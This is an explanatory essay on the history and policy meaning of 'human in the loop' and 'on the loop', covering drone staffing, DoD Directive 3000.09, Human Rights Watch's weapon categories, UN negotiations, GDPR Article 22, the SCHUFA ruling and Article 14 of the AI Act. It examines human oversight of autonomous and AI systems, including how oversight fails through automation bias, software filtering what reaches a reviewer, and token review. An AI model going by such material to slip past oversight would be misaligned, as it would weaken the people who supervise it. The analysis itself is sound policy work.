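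Staffing was another reason. The Predator, a drone widely used at the time, needed a pilot and a sensor operator. Aircraft could spend several hours a day flying to and from the area they were to watch. The US Air Force planned to let one pilot and four sensor operators control up to four aircraft during quiet stretches. Four aircraft would then need five people instead of eight. The Air Force also expected to cut the number of operators needed for transit by up to 40%.

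How many vehicles one person can handle depends on how long each can go unattended. If a drone needs 30 seconds of attention and can then fly on its own for 90, the operator has time for three others like it before it needs her again, so she can handle at most four. If better automation stretches the 90 seconds to 270, the limit rises to ten. An aircraft that she must fly continuously by hand leaves no time for another. In practice the number is usually lower, because two drones will sometimes need her at once and switching between them takes time.

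Chen and colleagues cite a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain in which messages interrupted people as they redirected missiles in flight. Their performance began to suffer at about 16 missiles, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers could handle well in earlier studies. Other experiments gave lower numbers, especially when the vehicles needed more manual control.

A person can control several aircraft and still be in the loop. The Air Force's own plan describes its near-term scheme for several aircraft per pilot as having a "man in the loop". But waiting for approval causes more delay as the number of aircraft grows. At level 5, while an operator deals with one drone, every other drone that has a proposal ready must wait. At level 6, the others can carry on without waiting.

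Air Force colonel Brandon Baker later made the case for larger numbers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, he argued that having people fly Predators and Reapers from ground stations "can't happen in the future". He wanted to take the man "out of the loop" for flying and put him "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small drones that could largely operate by themselves. A human would still decide on airstrikes, and so remain in the loop for those.

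The remaining reason was speed. *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies* would normally reserve the release of a lethal weapon for a person, but it says an automatic system might need the authority to shoot down a ballistic missile while its engines are still burning, because a person couldn't respond in time. The Flight Plan expected the problem to spread, because by 2047 machines would complete the OODA loop in microseconds or nanoseconds. At one microsecond per cycle, a machine would complete 180,000 cycles in the 0.18 seconds before a trained operator's hand began to respond.

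No one could approve such decisions one by one. Waiting even 30 seconds for a veto would lose the speed that was the reason for automating them. The supervisor would have to set limits beforehand, watch the general course of events, and stop the machine or change its level of autonomy if something went wrong. The plan said she could do this "instantaneously", but an order sent through a geostationary satellite would take a quarter of a second to arrive. The plan left open whether machines should have the authority to make lethal decisions. Political and military leaders would first have to resolve the legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

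## How did the phrases become statements of policy on weapons?

In 2009, Air Force planners wrote that humans would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" to describe how they expected to operate their drones. But at least ten years earlier, people developing armed drones were already using "in the loop" to tell the public which decisions they would reserve for a person.

### "Man in the loop" as a promise

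Air & Space Forces Magazine's *UCAVs Move Toward Feasibility* (1999) described plans by the US Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, for an uncrewed aircraft that would attack radars and anti-aircraft missiles. The aircraft would probably be able to take off, fly to its target and return by itself. One operator would manage several at once, and Armand Chaput of Lockheed Martin said his company had simulated up to six. The operator would have more to do when an aircraft released a weapon.

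Larry Birckelbaw, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that a "man in the loop" would remain at least for weapons release, and perhaps for more of the mission, "depending on the rules of engagement". A person would have to authorize lethal force. He added that no one at that point envisioned a machine deciding to launch weapons on its own.

Birmingham and Taylor had wanted to simplify the person's task or give it to a machine. The drone's developers planned to give nearly all of it to a machine and kept the last step for a person, apparently because they thought a person ought to take it. Birckelbaw was describing a design, but he was also giving a qualified assurance, because commanders can change rules of engagement and he spoke only of what people foresaw at the time.

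In the following decade a British air chief marshal, Brian Burridge, tied the phrase to the law of armed conflict, which requires an attacker to assess proportionality by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. In a passage that DiNapoli quotes, Burridge said a human at the end of the chain was expected to make the last assessment. He also wanted to keep "the commander, the analyst, those who wrestle with ambiguity" in the loop, not only the person who fires the weapon.

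### Three kinds of weapon

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gave the phrases the definitions that many later writers use. It sorted robotic weapons by how much a person has to do with their actions:

- *Human-in-the-loop weapons* pick targets and attack them "only with a human command".
- *Human-on-the-loop weapons* pick targets and attack them by themselves, but an operator oversees them and can override what they do.
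- *Human-out-of-the-loop weapons* can do both "without any human input or interaction".

Human Rights Watch presented this as a division that people already often made. In 2026, DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Defense Department to stop using the loop as a standard, still took his definitions from Human Rights Watch.

The organisation wanted a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons", so it had to decide whether the term covered weapons with a person on the loop. It counted them as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapons were effectively out of the loop. It cited support from Jeffrey Thurnher, an army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

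Under the three definitions, a weapon's category depends on what its operator has the power to do, but the exception makes it also depend on whether she has a real chance to do it. Human Rights Watch's definition gives no threshold, such as a number of seconds, for deciding whether she does. A government could therefore say a weapon has a human on the loop while Human Rights Watch calls it fully autonomous, and both could be using the 2012 definitions correctly.

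Human Rights Watch based its case for a ban partly on a forecast that robots would be unable to read people's intentions, as a soldier must to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant. It said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and cited experts who expected them within 20 to 30 years. Its argument about accountability depended less on what machines can do. If a robot chose an unlawful target by itself, it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and nobody could punish the robot. Proponents of the weapons answered that robots would not harm civilians out of fear or anger. Human Rights Watch replied that robots would also lack the compassion that restrains soldiers.

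### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The report came out on 19 November 2012. Two days later the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in January 2023. The directive's categories resemble the three above, but it does not name them after a loop.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS). Human Rights Watch (2013) matched this to its own out-of-the-loop category, but noted that the directive's term also covers weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls "human-supervised". The term covers these weapons because they can attack without further intervention, even if somebody is able to stop them.

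"Semi-autonomous" weapons engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Writers on the directive often treat this as the equivalent of "in the loop", but the two are only roughly equivalent. If an operator selects a column of six trucks and fires a missile that chooses which truck to hit, she is in the loop for the choice of column but not for the choice of truck.

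The directive's central requirement is that the people who command and operate either kind of weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level can differ with the weapon, place or type of warfare. Human judgement does not have to mean manual control, and can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

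For example, a commander might send an autonomous weapon to search a stretch of sea for two hours and sink any warship of a certain class. She has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but does not approve individual ships. The directive could permit this if the weapon had passed its tests and reviews and the level of judgement was appropriate to the circumstances.

Those conditions are fairly demanding. Testers must show that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Senior officials must approve a weapon that falls under the review rule before formal development and again before the military fields it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. The 2023 version also calls for the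 ability to deactivate a deployed AI system that behaves in unintended ways, which lets someone intervene as a supervisor if they notice the behaviour.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented that revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to FAS's summary, the 2012 text was meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, including human error, software faults and enemy cyber attacks. Under the directive, people were therefore a possible source of failure as well as a safeguard against it.

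DiNapoli, following the military ethicist Joseph Chapa, writes that the loop "exists nowhere in DoD policy", which is right about the directive but too broad as a general statement. A 2021 department press release said the rules of engagement for small drones still required a human in the loop. Such rules can determine a weapon's category. Just Security reported in July 2026 that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Like the agency with its refusal letters, a military could change the person's place in such a system by changing a rule, without changing the machine.

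The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, so software that finds and ranks targets for someone else to attack may fall outside it, however much it influences who is attacked. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

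### What officials committed themselves to

Outside the directive, American officials continued to refer to the loop. DiNapoli collects several statements from 2020 to 2024. The table lists them alongside Birckelbaw's and shows what each would exclude if taken literally.

| Speaker or document | Decisions concerned | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Birckelbaw, DARPA, 1999 | Weapons release by a planned combat drone | Release without a person's authorization, under the plans of the time |
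| General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, 2020 | Military decisions that need speed | Leaving certain ethical and moral decisions to machines |
| Colonel Marc Pelini, 2021 | Defence against small drones | A human out of the loop, unless somebody grants the authority |
| Craig Martell, 2024 | "Every autonomous decision" | Nothing |
| White House framework, 2024 | The president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | AI that agencies intend as a way of removing the human from critical actions |

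O'Shaughnessy commanded NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. He told a Senate committee that the military had to get away from "human in the loop", or sometimes "the human *is* the loop", and adopt "human on the loop" in order to decide "at the speed of relevance". He said machines would do what they could and should do, and identify the key areas in which people had to decide for ethical and moral reasons. The machine would therefore have an important part in determining which decisions reached a person, and the supervisor might never see an ethical decision that it failed to identify as one.

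Pelini worked in the office responsible for countering small drones. "We don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop," he told reporters. The press release described this as a requirement for a human *in* the loop, but his statement would also be true of a system with a human *on* the loop. He was reporting a limit on what his office could do, which a higher authority could lift.

Martell, the department's chief digital and AI officer, asked whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore." He may well have been right, since a drone's autopilot makes many decisions that no one would want to approve. Although he was not saying that machines should choose whom to kill, someone who had relied on the earlier assurances could no longer assume they covered every decision.

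The framework's nuclear wording, from the same year, is the firmest. It prohibits agencies from using AI with the intention of removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the order to launch to the warnings and assessments that reach the president. But the rule covers only what agencies intend. If officers began passing on a computer's assessments without examining them, a human would still be in the loop and the agency might not have broken the rule. A later administration could also replace the framework.

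These statements concern different decisions, so they do not contradict one another. They also do not show a steady retreat, since the loosest and the firmest both date from 2024.

### Defence against fast attacks

O'Shaughnessy's case for moving people onto the loop is strongest when they have very little time to act. A missile at five times the speed of sound, the usual threshold for "hypersonic", covers about 1.7 km a second. If a ship detects ten of them at 50 km, they arrive in under 30 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each interception can approve only five before the missiles hit, even if we ignore the time the interceptors need to reach their targets. If the system fires unless she stops it, it can engage all ten at once.

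With defensive weapons, people can die if the operator protecting them is slow to act. The targets are usually missiles or shells rather than people, so a mistaken interception often wastes only ammunition. But it can kill a crew if the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, as in accidents with the Patriot air-defence system.

Approval may add little at such speeds anyway. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator certifies the target. One former operator quoted by DiNapoli said the human "just presses the button" that authorizes the weapon to track and destroy, and that this was near the limit of what people can react to. Some critics have argued that an operator with so little time is really out of the loop, though formally in it.

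Cowen and Williams (2021), who work for a company that designs military control systems, weigh these arrangements for hypersonic warfare in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's air power centre. They favour management by consent except when there is almost no time left. Management by consent keeps operators engaged and so reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

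Cowen and Williams worry mainly about "brittle" automation, which copes with a problem until it suddenly fails. In their example, an uncrewed boat has to hold its position before launching a weapon. If seaweed fouls the propeller, the software raises the engine power to keep the boat in place. A supervisor who sees only the boat's position has no reason to intervene until the engine reaches its limit. Cowen and Williams want the system to warn the supervisor while it is still compensating, and to reduce its autonomy as conditions get worse. They propose experiments but report no results, so the essay does not establish that a warned supervisor would react in time.

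These specialists, writing for a NATO audience nearly nine years after *Losing Humanity*, also define the terms in their own way. For them, a person in the loop can start or stop the automation, while a person on the loop controls only its planning. Human Rights Watch would say that an operator who can stop a weapon is on the loop.

### Judgement or control at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A Group of Governmental Experts now works by consensus on the elements of a possible agreement. At its March 2026 session, the second-to-last of its three-year mandate, governments argued over "control" rather than the loop.

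The chair's revised draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This description depends on what the system *can* do, so it would probably include a weapon whose supervisor is able to intervene, as the Pentagon's definition does.

Many states insisted on meaningful human control, a proposed standard based on whether people have real influence over the outcome. The American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Other delegations rejected that wording as too weak.

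The difference would matter to the commander who sent a weapon out to sea. Suppose she used careful judgement, in good faith, when she chose the area, the time and the class of warship. An hour later, a ferry stops beside one of the warships to take off injured sailors. Under the American wording, her earlier judgement might well be enough. If the rule required control, she would probably need a way to learn about the ferry and call off the attack, or the weapon would have to work within limits tight enough to make such a surprise unlikely.

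The stricter rule requires a radio link to the weapon. An enemy can jam that link, and a weapon that must turn back whenever it loses the link is easy to defeat. States that expect to fight such an enemy have a reason to prefer "judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch. By the end of the session, more than 70 states supported starting negotiations based on the draft, according to campaign groups and other observers. The United States and Russia had opposed new legally binding rules before the session began.

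### Contracts, doctrine and a pending revision

In the same months, the Defense Department and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, argued publicly over who sets the limits. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

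According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), President Trump then tried to bar federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage national security systems. Anthropic sued. Its rival OpenAI reportedly agreed that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required.

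The department's position was that the government, not a supplier, decides which military uses are lawful. This has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. Anthropic's position also makes sense, because the government can easily change its own rules, and a contract would have held the department to a limit even after a change of policy. The reported OpenAI term gives less protection against such a change. It applies only where human control is already "required", and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement at a level the department considers appropriate.

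Two parties could sign a contract restricting "fully autonomous" weapons and still disagree about which weapons it covers. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisors have too little time to intervene. A department that used the directive's categories could call the same weapon "human-supervised" and conclude that the restriction did not apply.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported in June that a chapter on the future foresees a move from "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions" to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls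 for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing the present and only decisions that somebody has classed as critical, while the chapter is about the future. Someone who read only the reply would not have learned that the military was planning for something else.

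Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, was more open about where things were heading. AP reported that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, and that people would need confidence that AI would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That confidence would have to come from testing and limits set beforehand, and a person could have it without approving any particular strike.

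On 5 June the president ordered the Defense Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. The department may have revised the directive without publishing the new version, although the law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. If Congress enacted such rules, the department could not change them by itself.

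Hegseth planned a larger force without waiting for a public revision. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the services, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports on a memo she obtained that gives 1 October 2027 as the target for the command's initial operations. In the passage she quotes, the command's organisers describe the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and do not mention human supervision.

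## How did the phrases reach machine learning, law and business?

When Larry Birckelbaw of DARPA promised in 1999 to keep a "man in the loop" for weapons release, computer scientists were already using the phrase for other jobs. Anderson and Fort trace several of these uses. In 1979 Caid and Simmons applied it to a person who chose settings for a program that turned graphs and tables into equations, because the computer could not yet choose them efficiently. By 1993 some writers used it for any human involvement in a computer system. Two of the newer meanings lasted, one in simulation and one in machine learning.

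### A live person in a simulation

An airport simulation can generate the pilots as well as the aircraft, with rules for when each pilot brakes or turns. If a real person takes over one of the simulated cockpits, the simulation has a human in the loop. Anderson and Fort's earliest example of this use is a 1988 conference paper by Reynolds about simulations in which people act in real time.

A computer might simulate a day of air traffic in ten minutes, but when a person is in the cockpit, the simulation has to run in real time, or her reactions will come at the wrong moment. She closes a feedback loop much as the wartime gunner did. *Human In The Loop*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, dates such designs in flight simulators to the 1960s. These simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air.

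Training simulations adapt the operator, whereas Birmingham and Taylor had wanted to adapt the machine to its operator. Anderson and Fort cite a 1995 paper by Hopkinson and Sepúlveda in which the person is a "trainable component" of a larger system for military command. A trainee may have complete control over her simulated aircraft without moving a real one.

### People who train a model

In machine learning, a program works out rules from examples, and people often have to supply the right answer for each example, which researchers call labelling. By the early 1990s, researchers regularly used "human in the loop" for people who trained a program. Anderson and Fort cite a 1993 example from Damaris Ayuso.

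According to IEEE, the technique most closely associated with "human in the loop" is active learning. The program selects the examples it would learn most from, usually the ones it is least certain about, and a person labels only those.

Suppose an agency has scanned 1,000 application forms and wants software to learn how blurred a form can be before a clerk can't read it. The program has sorted the forms from sharpest to most blurred, so it only needs to find where the readable ones end. It shows the clerk form 500. If she can read it, the boundary is further on, so the program shows her form 750 next. Each answer halves the remaining range. The boundary could be in any of 1,001 places, and ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so ten labels are always enough. If the clerk had instead labelled ten forms picked at random, the boundary would on average still lie in a gap of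 about 170 forms, assuming it was equally likely to be anywhere.

Real data rarely fall into such a neat order, and people make mistakes, whose causes include disagreement between annotators, fatigue and lack of expertise, according to IEEE. With so few labels, one mistake can greatly affect the result. If the clerk wrongly marks form 500 as unreadable, the program searches the wrong half of the pile and never returns to the other.

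The clerk therefore strongly influences what the software learns, but labelling gives her no control over what it does afterwards. Once the agency starts using it, the software may reject a form that she could have read, and she may not hear about it. By the working definitions, she is out of the loop for every decision about an actual applicant.

Wilson and colleagues accept that this kind of training is a real loop, because a person's feedback on the program's output changes what it produces next. They add that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. The caseworker who must approve each refusal letter does provide oversight, but may not be part of a true loop. Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists use the same term for an annotator and for a manager who could, in theory, overrule an algorithm's hiring recommendation.

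### The Expert Group's three kinds of oversight

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, or AI HLEG, advised the European Commission on the ethics of AI. In December 2018 the group published draft guidelines with a section on human oversight that did not mention a loop. The group called for more or earlier human intervention where a system had a greater effect on society, and said that people who use AI at work should be free to depart from its recommendations. It also described a fallback in which a system that runs into trouble asks for a human operator before continuing.

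The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, introduced three terms:

- *Human in the loop* is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system.
- *Human on the loop* is the capability for human intervention during the system's design cycle, together with monitoring of its operation.
- *Human in command* is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it.

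The Expert Group added that intervention in every decision cycle "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". If a spam filter waited for somebody to approve each message, for example, the mail would pile up, and that person would have to read everyone's email. So the guidelines did not present a human in the loop as a standard for every system.

All three definitions describe what a person can do to a system from outside. For Birmingham and Taylor, the human in the loop was a component of the system, whereas the Expert Group's human in the loop only has to be able to intervene. The European Commission's website presents the three arrangements as ways to achieve "proper oversight mechanisms". Anderson and Fort point out that monitoring had been a secondary meaning of "in the loop" from early on, and that the Expert Group made oversight its whole meaning. The new meaning left out both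 the person as a component and the person who trains an algorithm.

A change between the draft and the final text reflects the same shift. The draft called for more testing and stricter governance when a system had more autonomy, but the final text called for them when humans could exercise less oversight.

The new definitions also conflict with those in weapons policy. The caseworker whose letters go out at five o'clock unless she stops them can intervene in every decision. She therefore seems to be in the loop by the Expert Group's definition, but Human Rights Watch would put her on the loop. The Expert Group defines a person on the loop as someone who intervenes in the design and monitors the results, without mentioning a power to stop a particular decision. Two years later, Cowen and Williams made a similar distinction in their essay on hypersonic warfare.

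Anderson and Fort object that "human in command" is so general that it could cover any problem an AI system might cause. In a factory where AI runs much of the production line, they argue, managers can't deal with every fault by switching the AI off. This is a good reason not to rely on an off switch, but it is a weaker objection to the rest of the definition, which includes deciding whether and where to use the system.

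### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The Expert Group's guidelines were not binding. EU law already regulated automated decisions about people through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and does not refer to a loop. As adopted, its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

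Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so adding a person can remove a legal protection. If the agency's software sends 400 refusal letters a day by itself, the article covers all of them. If a caseworker has to examine and approve each letter, the claimants lose their rights under the article, even though the software and the refusals may be the same.

The veto rule is harder to classify, because a letter that the caseworker never opened looks solely automated even though she could have stopped it. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, which suggests that having a person on the loop might not be enough to keep a decision outside the article's scope.

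When a human is involved in a decision, a claimant loses the GDPR's specific rights concerning automated decisions, including information about the logic behind them. The rest of the regulation still applies, so she can ask for a copy of her data and have errors corrected. Wilson and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that such decisions have no GDPR protection, but they are right that the rules give organisations a reason to say that a human took part. They describe a similar incentive in the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that the Commission has since withdrawn. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have gained by claiming a human in the loop without saying what the human did.

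The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), drawn up by Europe's data protection authorities, state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", so someone who routinely applies an automatic profile without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, explains that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added.

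The caseworker would struggle to do that with about a minute for each letter. But the guidelines set no minimum review time and no minimum override rate (the share of outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects). More than seven years later, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) noted that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

### The score and the person who uses it

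The EU's Court of Justice first had a chance to interpret Article 22 in a case about credit scores, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) reported. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

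SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions. It calculated the probability that somebody would repay, and the lender decided what to do. If this had been right, the involvement of an employee at the lender would have kept the whole process outside Article 22.

The CJEU disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract, as quoted in the National Law Review. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have refused to explain its calculation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained the score because it had not calculated it.

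After this ruling, knowing who acted last is not enough to tell whether Article 22 applies. A bank employee who must sign every refusal is in the loop by the working definition, but Article 22 may still cover the score on her screen, depending on how she uses it. If she regularly grants loans to people with poor scores because of something else in their files, the bank has a better argument that the score did not determine her decisions. The Court did not say how strongly a score must influence a decision for Article 22 to cover it.

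It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends. SCHUFA was a separate company that passed its score to a lender. An agency whose own software advises its caseworker might argue that its case is different. For Baum and Laux, when a score, ranking or recommendation legally counts as a decision is a separate question of interpretation that their account of who is in or on the loop cannot settle.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a broader view for practical purposes. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which disclaims any legal interpretation, lists as a misconception the idea that decision-making stops being automated once a human supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume automation and plan their oversight as though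 the system acted by itself.

The EDPS also warns against assuming that the people involved have any authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize British school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers predicted. Ofqual could truthfully have reported that outside experts were involved, but its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

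### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Recital 27, part of the law's explanatory introduction, refers to the Expert Group's guidelines and their principle of "human agency and oversight". But Article 14, the provision on human oversight, does not use the loop phrases. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include most of those used for credit scoring of individuals and software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

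As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

This list does not require anyone to approve each decision, so a system could act by default and still comply if its overseers had these abilities. Baum and Laux therefore classify the Act's human oversight as a form of human on the loop, with the added condition that the person is prepared and able to intervene effectively.

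Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The rule doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop", but it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

Adding a caseworker can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, so a claimant might lose her rights concerning solely automated decisions. The software would still be subject to Article 14 of the AI Act, and the agency would still be bound by the Act's requirement that organisations using high-risk systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a legal analysis of the two laws, argues that the quality of oversight still gets too little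 attention in both, and calls for organisations to keep assessing whether human control works.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The new dates, reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, including those for benefits and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

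Companies also need technical standards that turn the list of abilities into something they can test. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, issued its own guideline on human oversight while the European standard was still in development. In May, the EDPS (2026) published a checklist that covers reviewer training, including practice on known failures and on resisting excessive trust in the system. If an update changes the system's logic, the organisation should also reconsider its oversight procedure, because the reviewers' training may be out of date. After a failure, it should look for the underlying cause instead of scapegoating the reviewer.

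### What speakers say the person does

The AI Act requires someone who can override a high-risk AI system, but it does not require that person to approve every decision. Despite the wording of Article 14, people often describe the Act as requiring a human in the loop. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion article for The Next Web, calls a human in the loop a crucial part of the Act's system for high-risk AI. McClune also complains that nobody says exactly how to comply. This is a little harsh, since Article 14 includes a list of requirements, although a company could reasonably want more guidance.

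McClune uses the contractors who grade OpenAI's chatbot answers to show what the job involves. She cites a September report by 404 Media that several of them had been fired for using AI to do the grading. The contractors' work helps to train the model, but grading an answer does not let them stop it from reaching a user. The article thus illustrates a legal duty of oversight with a job from the machine-learning sense of the phrase.

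American officials use "human in the loop" as an assurance about the government's use of AI. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, a FedScoop commentary on federal agencies, describes an assumption among policymakers that accountability survives as long as a person remains involved. A reviewer can be involved yet lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. The commentary argues for more attention to who can suspend a system and who answers for its failures. In its June 2026 assurance about critical decisions, the Pentagon did not say who could suspend the system.

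FedScoop's commentator says that officials "increasingly" emphasize a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues write that the phrase is increasingly used to reassure people, which they call "humanwashing". Neither counts how often the phrase is used over time, so their impressions may be right but don't show how fast it has spread.

Companies describe several different jobs for the human in the loop. The table draws on IBM's explainer *What is human-in-the-loop?* and interviews in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. The right-hand column applies the test of what happens if the person does nothing.

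| Speaker and setting | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, general definition | Takes part "at some point in the AI workflow" | Depends on the system |
| Babak Hodjat, Cognizant, on its in-the-loop agents | Signs off on the transactions that an agent initiates | The transaction waits |
| Babak Hodjat, Cognizant, on its on-the-loop agents | Reviews transactions that the system singles out | The others go ahead |
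| Fern Halper, industry analyst, on call centres | Handles exceptions that the AI agent can't resolve | The agent deals with the other calls |
| Mike Kazmier, Banyan Software | Acts as an "orchestrator" and remains responsible for the AI's output | Not specified |

Cognizant's sign-off fits the working definition of a human in the loop, and the company says it builds the requirement into its agents. IBM's definition could include the employee who signs off, but it could equally include someone who labelled training data two years earlier. A customer who hears only the phrase cannot tell which one a company means.

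When a person sees only the exceptions, her influence depends on the software that picks them. Suppose a software agent processes 1,000 refunds a day and refers 20 to an employee for a decision. The other 980 go through without her. If five of the 1,000 are fraudulent and the agent refers two of them, she can stop at most two, however carefully she works.

According to the EDPS, one flawed assumption about oversight is that systems will hand over unusual cases. A system may register high uncertainty and carry on anyway because nobody gave it a way to refer the case to a human. In the EDPS's example, benefits software should alert an operator when someone's income records conflict with her declared income. Its designers have to anticipate that conflict, or at least give the software a way to recognize cases it isn't equipped to handle. Hodjat says Cognizant has agents that check other agents'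 work and call in a person where necessary. This may catch cases that the first agent missed, but software still determines what the person sees.

Some people who advise companies dismiss the phrase. Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, told TechTarget that it is "essentially a meaningless phrase", because companies put a person in the loop without giving her enough authority. He wants them to name the person responsible and let her "push the red button" without being penalized. Halper sees many organisations using the phrase as reassurance before defining the role. She cares whether the person is reasoning about the work or merely clicking "approve".

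Hodjat expects Cognizant to move more agents from human sign-off to human supervision as its trust in them grows. TechTarget also cites a 2026 Deloitte report that found 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, but only 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them.

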